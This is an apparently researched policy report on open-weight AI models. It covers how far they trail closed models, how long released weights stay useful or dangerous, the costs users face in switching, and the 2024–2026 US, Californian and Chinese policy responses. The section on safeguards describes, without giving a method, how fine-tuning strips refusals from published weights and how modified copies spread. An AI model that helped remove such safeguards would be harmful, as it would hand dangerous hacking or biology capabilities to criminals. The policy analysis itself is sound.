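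On 4 November, less than five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with similar hacking skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. The models performed about equally well, and neither finished the hardest network. The US government had been able to switch off Mythos within hours, but it has no comparable way to switch off Kimi.

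### How far open models trail closed ones

An analyst measures the lag by finding the day a closed model first reached an open model's score on the same test. The result depends heavily on the choice of test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general ability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counts only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own general index and has a separate one for hacking. AISI's figures cover only hacking.

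| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
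| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two leading open models | 4–7 months |

In December, AISI judged that its July gap had broadly held.

The lag also depends on the day of measurement. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was 64 days behind. On 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone does, then drops suddenly. A single measurement can therefore make open models look as if they are falling behind or catching up when neither is happening.

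The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same general ability as a closed model from December 2025 and the same hacking ability as one from February 2026. By that measure, open models are closer to closed ones in hacking than in general ability, which is the opposite of what Epoch's two indexes suggest.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer gap may better reflect how far behind open models are on unfamiliar work.

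A lag of a few months can also mean a large or small difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they could complete. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

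All these measurements leave out models that laboratories have trained but not released. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can compare it with its own private ones, but a bank preparing its defences usually can't. For the bank, three to seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long an ability publicly known to exist in a closed model takes to reach people who can remove the safeguards. The delay could be longer for the kinds of work that private benchmarks test.

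### When a model stops being worth using

The same progress makes released models obsolete. There is little reason to start a new product on the leaked 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, since far better models now run on a laptop. Even if Meta could delete every copy, doing so might not hinder criminals much.

Falling prices also give users a reason to switch to newer models. Mozilla found that the lowest price for using a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. A company that keeps an old model may therefore pay several times what its competitors pay for the same work. But prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level.

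An economically outdated model can stay in use for years. Downloaded weights never expire, and a user with a well-tested product may decide that replacing its model isn't worth the trouble. In 2025, Hugging Face still recorded millions of downloads a month of GPT-2, from 2019, and of BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

Those counts are a poor measure of use. Automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloaded a model once and runs it every day adds only one download. A researcher could learn more by surveying companies about which models they run and when they last replaced one. Download counts do rule out the idea that people drop a model as soon as a better one appears.

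### When a model stops being dangerous

A model can be commercially worthless and still do harm. Suppose a released model causes 10 units of harm a month, and a government could somehow recall every copy after three months. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in month five, criminals switch to it and the recall prevents only 20 units of harm. If no one does, and defenders take until month 24 to make the model harmless, the recall prevents 210 units.

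The harm from being unable to recall a model is therefore limited to what the model would do before someone publishes an equally dangerous one or defences catch up, whichever happens first. Because several laboratories publish similar models every few months, that harm may be quite small for any single model, which is the best argument for treating permanence as a minor problem.

But the second developer's model is permanent too, and it raises the baseline of what criminals can do. If every developer had stopped after the first model, its permanence would have mattered until month 24. Each release matters only briefly only if others keep following it, and people who want governments to wait would like to interrupt those releases.

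Defences take much longer to build against some harms than others. In hacking, an old model may become less useful to attackers as defenders improve. A company that uses a newer model to find and repair flaws in its software leaves fewer for attackers to find with the old one. This helps only where people install the repairs, and many hospitals and water companies run software that is years out of date.

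Some hacking skills also remain useful as software is updated. According to Epoch AI, in October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Every new fix shows where a flaw was, so a model with this skill can keep building new attacks. It will stay useful to criminals until software makers deliver fixes faster than the model can exploit them, even if better models appear.

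Other harms need only a fixed level of skill. An image model that could produce a convincing fake of a real person in 2023 can still do so, and no software update can protect the victim. Models released years ago can already write the fluent, friendly letters in Portuguese that a fraudster needs. Better models might make these crimes cheaper or more common, but the old models will keep working unless banks, websites and the police find ways to stop the fakes and fraud.

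Biology could be the slowest area to improve, because correct instructions for making a virus stay correct after newer models are released. Özcan and colleagues propose more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make an old model less dangerous without changing its weights. Nearly every supplier would have to take part, since a criminal could order from any that didn't.

By 2020, hobbyists had published designs for a semi-automatic carbine, and few people with a 3D printer would now choose the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Deleting the Liberator's 2013 files would make almost no difference today. The pistol can still kill someone, though, and the newer designs are just as hard to remove.

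### Whether safeguards last

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that safeguards built into open models don't last, which makes the permanence of a release more worrying. Fine-tuning can still remove refusals, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of open models. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it, even though OpenAI had taken more care than most developers.

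Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop working attacks on software. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than some other Chinese open models. That may help a company that runs the original version, but it offers little protection against someone who alters the weights.

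Filtering the training data, which Bengio and colleagues found promising, is only a partial solution because a determined group can still train the missing knowledge back in or supply it in documents for the model to read. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge after training and to make weights resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues note criticism that these methods weaken useful abilities or fail against people trying to get around them, but think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

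Even a strong safeguard is hard to rely on, because only one person has to defeat it. A specialist who spends a month removing it can upload the modified model for everyone else to use, and that copy is as permanent as the original. Anthropic could strengthen Fable's classifier when Amazon found a weakness, but the safeguards in a downloaded model stay as they were on release day while methods of removing them improve. A safeguard that lasted six months could still be worth having against hacking, though probably not against biological weapons.

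### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of harmful incidents, sorted by the age of the model involved. Each entry would need to include the model's release date, whether someone had modified it, and whether a newer open model could have done the same job.

If nearly all serious incidents involved models less than six months old, criminals would appear to switch to new models as quickly as other users do, and the permanence of any one release would matter little. If three-year-old models kept turning up, incident records would need to include the reason, because a fraudster who uses an old model out of habit could easily switch to a new one, and recalling the old one would achieve nothing. The case for treating permanence as a serious problem would be strongest if old models kept causing harm that no later open model could have caused, perhaps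 because later developers had filtered their training data.

Such a record would be hard to compile, because developers of open models cannot see how people use their copies. Investigators would have to find the model on a seized computer or inside malware, and ordinary fraud rarely gets that kind of investigation. A record that relied on company reports would therefore overcount closed models and undercount old open ones.

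Laboratories could fill part of the gap by testing an open model from 2025 every year against the same simulated company network, updated each time with another year of software patches and whatever defensive tools ordinary companies had bought by then. A steep fall in the model's success rate would mean that it was quickly becoming less dangerous. Nobody could safely run the equivalent experiment with a virus, so estimates for biology will have to rest on narrower evidence, such as how many DNA suppliers refuse a suspicious order.

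## What it costs users to change models

When a model developer stops publishing weights, or a government bans a family of models, the people who built on that family eventually have to switch to another model. Supporters of an open standard expect switching to be hard, while people who think release policy stays reversible expect it to be fairly easy. Developers who build on open models have often changed which ones they prefer since 2023, but there is much less evidence about what they would do if they had to give up open weights altogether.

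### What a user has to redo

A hospital that drafts discharge letters with an open model depends on its prompts, the instructions sent with each request, as well as on the weights. Its engineers have adjusted the wording of those prompts until this particular model stopped leaving out the dosage. Another model will make different mistakes. The engineers can rerun their old test questions to find out what the change has broken.

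Fine-tuning ties a user more closely to one model. Many teams store their tuning as an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights. Each adjustment applies to a specific part of one model, so the file is useless with another model family and usually with the next version of the same model. The training examples can be reused. A hospital that kept ten thousand corrected letters can tune a new model on them in days, but a hospital that bought a finished model from a contractor may have only the weights, without the examples.

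Serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, is less of an obstacle. Popular programs such as vLLM run most open model families and accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its hosted models, so an application may need little more than a new address and model name to switch. Hardware matters mainly when the new model is bigger than the old one or the user changes chips. Software written for Huawei's chips needs reworking to run on Nvidia's, but this ties the user to a chipmaker rather than to a particular model.

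Getting a new model certified can take longer than all the engineering work. A hospital's safety board or a bank's risk team approves one version of a model for one task, so any replacement needs a new approval.

| What the user has | Moving to another open model | Moving to a hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reword and retest | Reword and retest |
| Test questions | Keep | Keep |
| Tuned weights | Discard, then retune on the same examples | Discard, then use the provider's tuning service if there is one |
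| Serving software | Usually keep | No longer needed |
| Hardware | Keep if the new model fits | No longer needed |
| Staff skills | Mostly keep | Partly unused, and hard to rebuild later |
| Certification | Repeat | Repeat, and again when the provider retires the version |
| Data that may not leave the premises | No change | New contracts and security checks, or no legal way to move |

The two moves differ most clearly in the last row. Users can also take a middle course by renting an open model from a hosting company in their own country. Many American startups do this with Chinese models so that their users' data stays in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

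Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Many users would therefore already have some experience with hosted models if they had to switch. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those who stayed to name operational problems, while cost and compliance made little difference.

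### From Llama to Qwen

Most of the evidence about which open models people build on comes from Hugging Face. For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there, counting both downloads and derivatives (fine-tuned versions and other adaptations). They included derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose uploaders had named a tracked model as the parent, but excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

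In December 2023, Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives. Meta's Llama then became the most common base, peaking at 44% in August 2024, but fell to 11% by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Total downloads changed more slowly, and Qwen passed Llama only in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

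In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a technology with a decisive lead wins every later adopter. Developers changed their favourite model family twice in little over two years, so neither Mistral's lead nor Llama's was decisive. This is fairly strong evidence against lock-in among people starting new projects, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because Lambert and Brand's monthly shares cover only new derivatives. A company that tuned Llama in 2024 and still runs it does not appear in the 2026 figures, so Llama's share could have collapsed even if no existing users left.

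Some existing users stayed with older models, or at least kept downloading them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers Hugging Face's weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Using the paper's public dashboard, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people and automated systems downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own August report, reports that no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. But models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on the site, so a bank choosing a large model to read loan applications can learn little from these totals.

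Qwen's lead may last longer than those of earlier model families. Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to Constellation Research, 4.7 times as many as Llama has, with another 180 to 210 added each day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's own count is more than 300,000. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes a possible cycle in which a popular family attracts more derivatives and the derivatives attract more users. Llama presumably had the same advantage in 2024, but Meta then released little that developers wanted as much as Alibaba's newer models, and later kept its most advanced model closed. The strength of Qwen's lead will be easier to judge if Alibaba's models ever fall behind those of its competitors.

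### The rise from 4.5% to 63%

Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, has moved faster than downloads. Researchers measure this usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of the tokens going to open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. Their data covered only the ten busiest open models each month, so zero means that none of Meta's Llama models made the list. Xiaomi released an open model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January 2026.

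Chinese open models' share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter rose greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026 on all the figures cited here, but the figures for 2026 differ. The widely repeated claim of a rise from 4.5% to 63%, which RedMonk cites from another report, compares a six-month average with a single week. Park, summarising a CNBC investigation, gives 4.5% as the average for the first half of 2025, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) traces the 63% to an estimate by the financial site GuruFocus for the first week of July 2026. CNBC, publishing that same week, put the highest weekly share among American companies at 46%. In the middle of the month, Fortune (2026) called 58% a record, which it could not have been if the share had already reached 63%. The analysts probably defined companies or models differently.

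OpenRouter's customers are an unusual sample. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, the platform's data leaves out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own premises. It therefore misses a hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers, or a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI. Such users also have the most to redo if they change models.

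Token counts give a lot of weight to a few kinds of work. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), accounts that behave like automated agents made 21% of requests in November 2026 but used 79% of the tokens, because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at every step. Open-weight models handled 78% of all tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, yet customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. Those shares imply that tokens from closed models cost roughly ten times as much, on average, as tokens from open ones. Companies seem to have moved their high-volume work to open models while paying for closed ones where they thought the difference mattered.

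Another gateway shows a similar trend. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens at Vercel, a web application host, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's gateway also lets developers choose among many models, so it may attract the same kind of flexible customer.

### Who stays with a model

A model's share can fall because its users leave or because new users choose something else. OpenRouter handled 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before. A model that started with 40% of tokens and kept the same traffic would have ended up with 1.6% without losing any users.

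In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) followed the same users over time to see who stayed with a model, using OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They could see each request's model and length, but not its text. For the most widely used models, they found early groups of users, which they called foundational cohorts, who stayed far longer than people who arrived later. They named this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. Their explanation is that some users have a job that no earlier model did well, and they keep the first model that does it well.

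The retention data alone don't show whether those early users stayed because the model suited them or because they had built too much around it to leave. Aubakirova and colleagues also inferred "low switching friction" from how quickly new open models gained traffic, but some of that traffic probably came from new projects with nothing to switch from.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that also uses OpenRouter data, suggests that customers switch models less. Changing models there takes little more than typing a different name, yet only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month of the sample, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. Applications might still replace their model every few months, which one month of data would not show.

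Many users seem to move quickly to a newer version of the same model family. Yicai Global reported 65 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 and 15.4 trillion for plain V4.1-Flash in the week ending 22 November 2026. If "1017" refers to a release date of 17 October, the update had about four-fifths of the two versions' combined traffic within about five weeks. Some of the remaining traffic may come from companies that had tested the older version and saw no reason to repeat the tests.

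### SEA-LION's changes of base

SEA-LION, Singapore's national language model, has changed base models several times. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, started it because the leading models were poor at Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. In December 2023 the programme released two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that it had trained from scratch.

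AI Singapore built the second version in mid-2024 by continuing to train Meta's Llama 3 on regional text. Llama 3 could already write and reason, so the team could use its limited computing power on languages. Late that year, AI Singapore released third-generation models based on Google's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The fourth generation began in August 2025 with a model based on Gemma 3, and in November AI Singapore added a 32-billion-parameter version based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

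AI Singapore had used Google's models after Meta's and before Alibaba's, although news reports described the November release as a switch from Meta to Alibaba. The Gemma version remained available alongside the Qwen one. The organization was building on whichever open model suited it at the time, and sometimes on two at once.

The team could reuse its regional text and its test suite, SEA-HELM, which scores any model on Southeast Asian languages, but it had to repeat the training. For the Qwen version, this meant training on a little over 100 billion tokens of regional text, about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba had used to train Qwen3. This was manageable for a national laboratory whose engineers had already done it with other models, but it would be a large job for a hospital.

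The change to Qwen was less convenient for people who had built on SEA-LION. The first models from Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian project, were further-trained versions of the SEA-LION models based on Llama and Gemma. Its developers could keep those models, but to use Singapore's Qwen version they would have to repeat their own training. If a base model's makers spend a few months on a change, several other teams may each have to spend a few months adapting to it.

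### Other national models

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Chavez and two colleagues compiled the index for the Center for a New American Security. Developers disclosed how they built 40 of its 50 language-model projects. Seventeen of these projects started from scratch, 19 adapted someone else's open weights, and four did both.

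The 23 projects that adapted open weights name 36 base models in total, since some used more than one. Llama appears 14 times, Mistral's models seven, Gemma six, Qwen five, and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper three. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all used Llama. National projects have therefore been slower than Hugging Face's users to take up Qwen, although four added it in 2025. Two were in Thailand, one was in Uganda, and one was K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates.

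The index does not reliably show when a project changed its base model. Chavez counts SEA-LION as the only Qwen-based project before 2025, apparently because the index dates each project by its launch. SEA-LION's Qwen version came out almost two years after the project launched.

Mistral's models were the base for Denmark's and Poland's national projects, among others, but no new project in the index chose them after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. PLLuM's developers also released versions based on Llama, so they did not rely on one supplier. Bulgaria's BgGPT started on a Mistral model in early 2024 and moved to Gemma 2 later that year.

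Chavez expects that if Meta and Alibaba publish less, governments will look for other open models or train their own. Chavez does not include hosted closed models among the alternatives, which makes sense because a ministry that wants a national model usually wants to hold the weights. Of the 50 projects, 43 have released their weights in some form or say they will. These governments seem to care much more about having open weights than about who developed them.

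### A hospital has to leave

Suppose a government tells hospitals to stop using models from a particular country. One hospital uses a tuned open model, run on its own servers, to draft letters and summarise patient notes. It has kept its tuning examples and test questions, and its servers can run another open model of similar size. The costs below are assumptions, in thousands of dollars, and include staff time. The upgrade column shows what the hospital would have spent anyway to adopt the next version of its old model.

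| One-off cost | Ordinary upgrade | Another open family | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and connections to other software | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Retuning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tests, with doctors checking the answers | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Safety approval | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Staff training | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Data contracts, security review, removing names | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| **Total** | **140** | **210** | **330** |

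Moving to another open model family costs the hospital $210,000, but $140,000 of that is for work it would have done at its next upgrade. If the government lets it wait until then, the ban adds only $70,000 to its costs. For 500 such hospitals, the total would be $35 million if they could all wait and $105 million if they all had to move at once. Hospitals that moved at once would get some value from having newer models sooner, but a government could still save them a good deal of money by setting a deadline that matches their upgrade schedules.

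Moving to a hosted model costs the hospital another $120,000, all of it because patient data leaves the hospital's premises. If the law forbids that, the hospital cannot make the move.

The hospital also has to compare running costs. Say it makes two million requests a year, each with 10,000 tokens of notes. That is 20 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 a year at the $5.00 per million that Park gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the hospital's own servers cost $80,000 a year to run, the hosted model would cost $20,000 more, plus the charge for its answers. What the hospital originally paid for the servers should not affect the decision, because that money is gone either way.

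Agents could easily produce five times as many requests, which would raise the hosted bill to $500,000. If the servers could handle the extra work, staying with open weights would save $420,000 a year, more than the total one-off cost of moving to the hosted model. Renting an open model would be far cheaper than either option. At the $0.14 per million tokens that Park gives for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the larger workload would cost $14,000 a year, although the hospital would still need $120,000 of data protection work.

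If a hospital no longer had its old tuning examples and doctors had to write and check new ones for $300,000, moving to another family of open-weight models would cost $510,000. Keeping those examples is probably the cheapest way for a user to limit the cost of switching.

### Tied to one model or to open weights

Users may be able to switch easily from one open model to another and still depend heavily on having some open model. SEA-LION's developers moved between suppliers without much difficulty, but relying on a closed model would have meant abandoning the project's purpose. The hospital could switch model families for $70,000 at the right moment, but might have no legal way to use a hosted model.

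Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advises companies that depend on Chinese open models to keep a backup provider and avoid building anything that works with only one model family. This protects them well if Alibaba stops publishing, but it would do little if every capable developer stopped, because they would have no new open family to move to.

Users are only weakly tied to particular model families and can switch at moderate cost. This makes it easier for a government to restrict one country's models, but harder for a country to get the world to keep building on its models. Restricting all new open releases would cost much more, and hospitals, ministries and others that keep their data in-house would have the fewest alternatives.

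Users can depend on open weights in general without being locked in. A company that uses open models because they cost a tenth as much would make the same choice if it were starting over, and a hospital that cannot send records abroad is constrained by a privacy rule rather than by its past choice of model. These users would still oppose a general restriction, perhaps more strongly than people who stay with a model out of habit, because they would lose something they value.

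Nobody has observed a large group of users losing access to new open models, so estimates of how it would affect them are mostly guesswork. Smaller shocks could provide some evidence. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, its customers could pay more, find another host for the same weights, choose another open family, or move to a closed model. OpenRouter could follow the accounts that used DeepSeek in July and publish how many made each choice. If most of those that left DeepSeek's models went to Qwen or Kimi, that would suggest they were attached to open weights in general, or at least to low prices. If most accounts paid more or only changed hosts, they would seem more attached to DeepSeek's models.

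OpenRouter's records would not cover a hospital that runs models on its own servers. Researchers would need to ask such organisations when they last replaced a model, what they moved to, how many days each part of the work took, and whether they still had the examples they had used for tuning. The national projects that started from Llama would be easier to follow, because there are only a dozen or so and most publish their weights. Their next choice of base model will show whether other governments can change suppliers as easily as Singapore and Bulgaria.

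## What happened when governments and developers turned back

Hospitals, hosting companies and startups that depend on open weights have good reason to fight any move to take them away. They had several chances to do so between 2024 and 2026, when legislators in California and officials in Washington and Beijing proposed limits on open models, and Meta and Alibaba became less willing to publish their best ones. Supporters of openness got the result they wanted both times in the United States and a fairly mild draft rule in China, but they had almost no influence on what the companies did.

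### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, and take reasonable care that the models did not cause or enable a catastrophe.

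*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the bill among proposals to limit the distribution of open models. The bill did not ban publishing weights, but many feared that no open release could count as reasonable care, because developers can do little about what strangers do with weights once they are published. In response, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and many startups still opposed the bill.

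Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but does not restrict open release.

The defeat of SB 1047 is weak evidence that openness had become hard to reverse. Both houses passed the bill despite the lobbying. The governor vetoed it mostly because of its criteria for which models to cover, and a different governor might have signed it.

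### Washington's threat against Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for website coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

American officials reacted within a week. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. News outlets then reported that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models altogether.

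These officials had no obvious legal tool. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to a foreign organisation, not what they may receive from it. A listing therefore probably would not have stopped American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence, although according to SiliconANGLE it would in effect have done so. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and the US government's own testers still evaluated its GLM-5.2 in 2026.

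Sanctions could reach further by forbidding most dealings with a company. But the main US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and TikTok used that exemption in 2020 to persuade a court to block a ban on new downloads of its app. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. Even the US export rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempted published weights. Cheung and Wang make the broader claim that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. They think Beijing supports open release partly to exploit that gap.

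### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The industry letter defending open weights is dated 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3 came out. It had 235 signatories within days and about 270 by August. Besides the chip and cloud companies, the signatories include Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens and Uber, which are mainly users of AI. Their signatures are some of the best evidence that open models have gained defenders outside the industry that makes and hosts them.

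The letter on Microsoft's website does not mention China. Its signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibiting open weights as a category, but the officials had threatened only Chinese models. The signatories also accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern and say it should be handled through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", which could include penalties against Moonshot if Kratsios was right. An American developer could have signed the letter and still welcomed the exclusion of a Chinese competitor.

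Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied a few days later that the company had never advocated one. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not address either of the dangers that worry him most. It would not stop an authoritarian government from building a powerful model, which might be most dangerous if the government trained it in secret and gave it only to its army. It would not stop hackers or terrorists either, because it would not apply to most of them. Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in addition to the safety tests he had already asked for.

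*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, raises a similar objection to restrictions in general. It asks whether closing off one supplier controls a dangerous ability or only changes who can get it easily. A ban on American companies' use of Kimi would not even have made the model harder for criminals to get, because they could still have downloaded the same file.

By the end of July, the American developers with the most to gain from a ban had publicly opposed one, or at least opposed restricting open weights in general. No ban seems to have followed. OpenRouter, an American company, was still routing a lot of traffic to DeepSeek's models in late November.

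### The August exemption

In August 2026 the US government's new framework for reviewing AI models exempted American open-weight models. Amodei had just praised industry proposals to test every highly capable model, open or closed and from any country. Brookings commentary that month expressed concern that American rules might penalise open models and so favour closed ones, but the exemption favoured open models.

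The exemption was a more solid success for supporters of openness than the end of the July threat. Officials had an actual policy and wanted more testing, and they still exempted the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. But winning an exemption in a new framework is easier than defending an old right, because nobody has to give anything up.

The exemption also divides the companies that signed the letter. It spares developers of American open models from review but doesn't help companies that earn their money by hosting Kimi or Qwen. If the US government later acts against Chinese models alone, some of the hosting companies' allies from July may no longer support them.

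### Beijing's talks with its own companies

Chinese officials were discussing whether to stop foreigners from downloading Chinese models while American officials talked about blocking the same downloads in the United States. According to Gradient Flow, China's Ministry of Commerce had been leading closed-door talks since June, with the state planning agency taking part. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, dates the first Reuters report on the talks to 7 July.

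The options varied widely. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes simple licensing for weaker models, closer control and monitoring for stronger ones, and harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. RANE adds that officials might treat the theft or leak of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. CNAS reports that officials even considered barring the public release of the most advanced models.

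TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on the proposal that mattered most for open weights. Foreigners would lose the right to download the weights of China's best models but could still use them online. Little would have changed for a startup in Nairobi that already rents Qwen from Alibaba, but a ministry that wanted its own copy would have had to use an older model or one from another country.

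People in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese companies lose their foreign users. They published no equivalent of the American letter.

### The October draft

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

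The 2026 draft of China's export control catalogue adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The rules for AI depend on how a company takes its model abroad. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the commerce ministry's explanation. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes some of the banned items.

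| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights that contain restricted technology | Automatic licence |
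| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Exports a banned technology, such as the core of a model trained on key sensitive national data | Forbidden |

An automatic licence should take almost no time. The ministry's phrase for it roughly means that a company can export as soon as it files.

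The draft sets looser requirements for publishing weights than for private sales. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted closed model on a Jakarta bank's own servers, but it would get an automatic licence to publish the weights for anyone, including the bank. This suggests that keeping its technology at home is not the government's only aim.

Beijing may also want export controls as something to bargain with, since they would let it offer friendly countries easier access. The ministry promised extra help with exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted.

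### What the draft means for the next model

According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the top of the market, and China's Ministry of Commerce says the vast majority of AI technology will remain freely exportable. In its answers to reporters, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry adds that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that officials will remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A model could therefore be restricted at release and freely exportable a year or two later.

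This is close to the tiers that Cheung and Wang predicted in August, except that the draft offers an automatic licence where they expected a security review.

Lawyers who commented in the first days were more concerned about the registration rule than about the controls themselves. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), Ren Qing of Global Law Office said the additions were limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies, and did not expect them to unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Ting Peng of BZW Law Firm warned that the registration rule reaches beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments, intellectual property deals and company sales.

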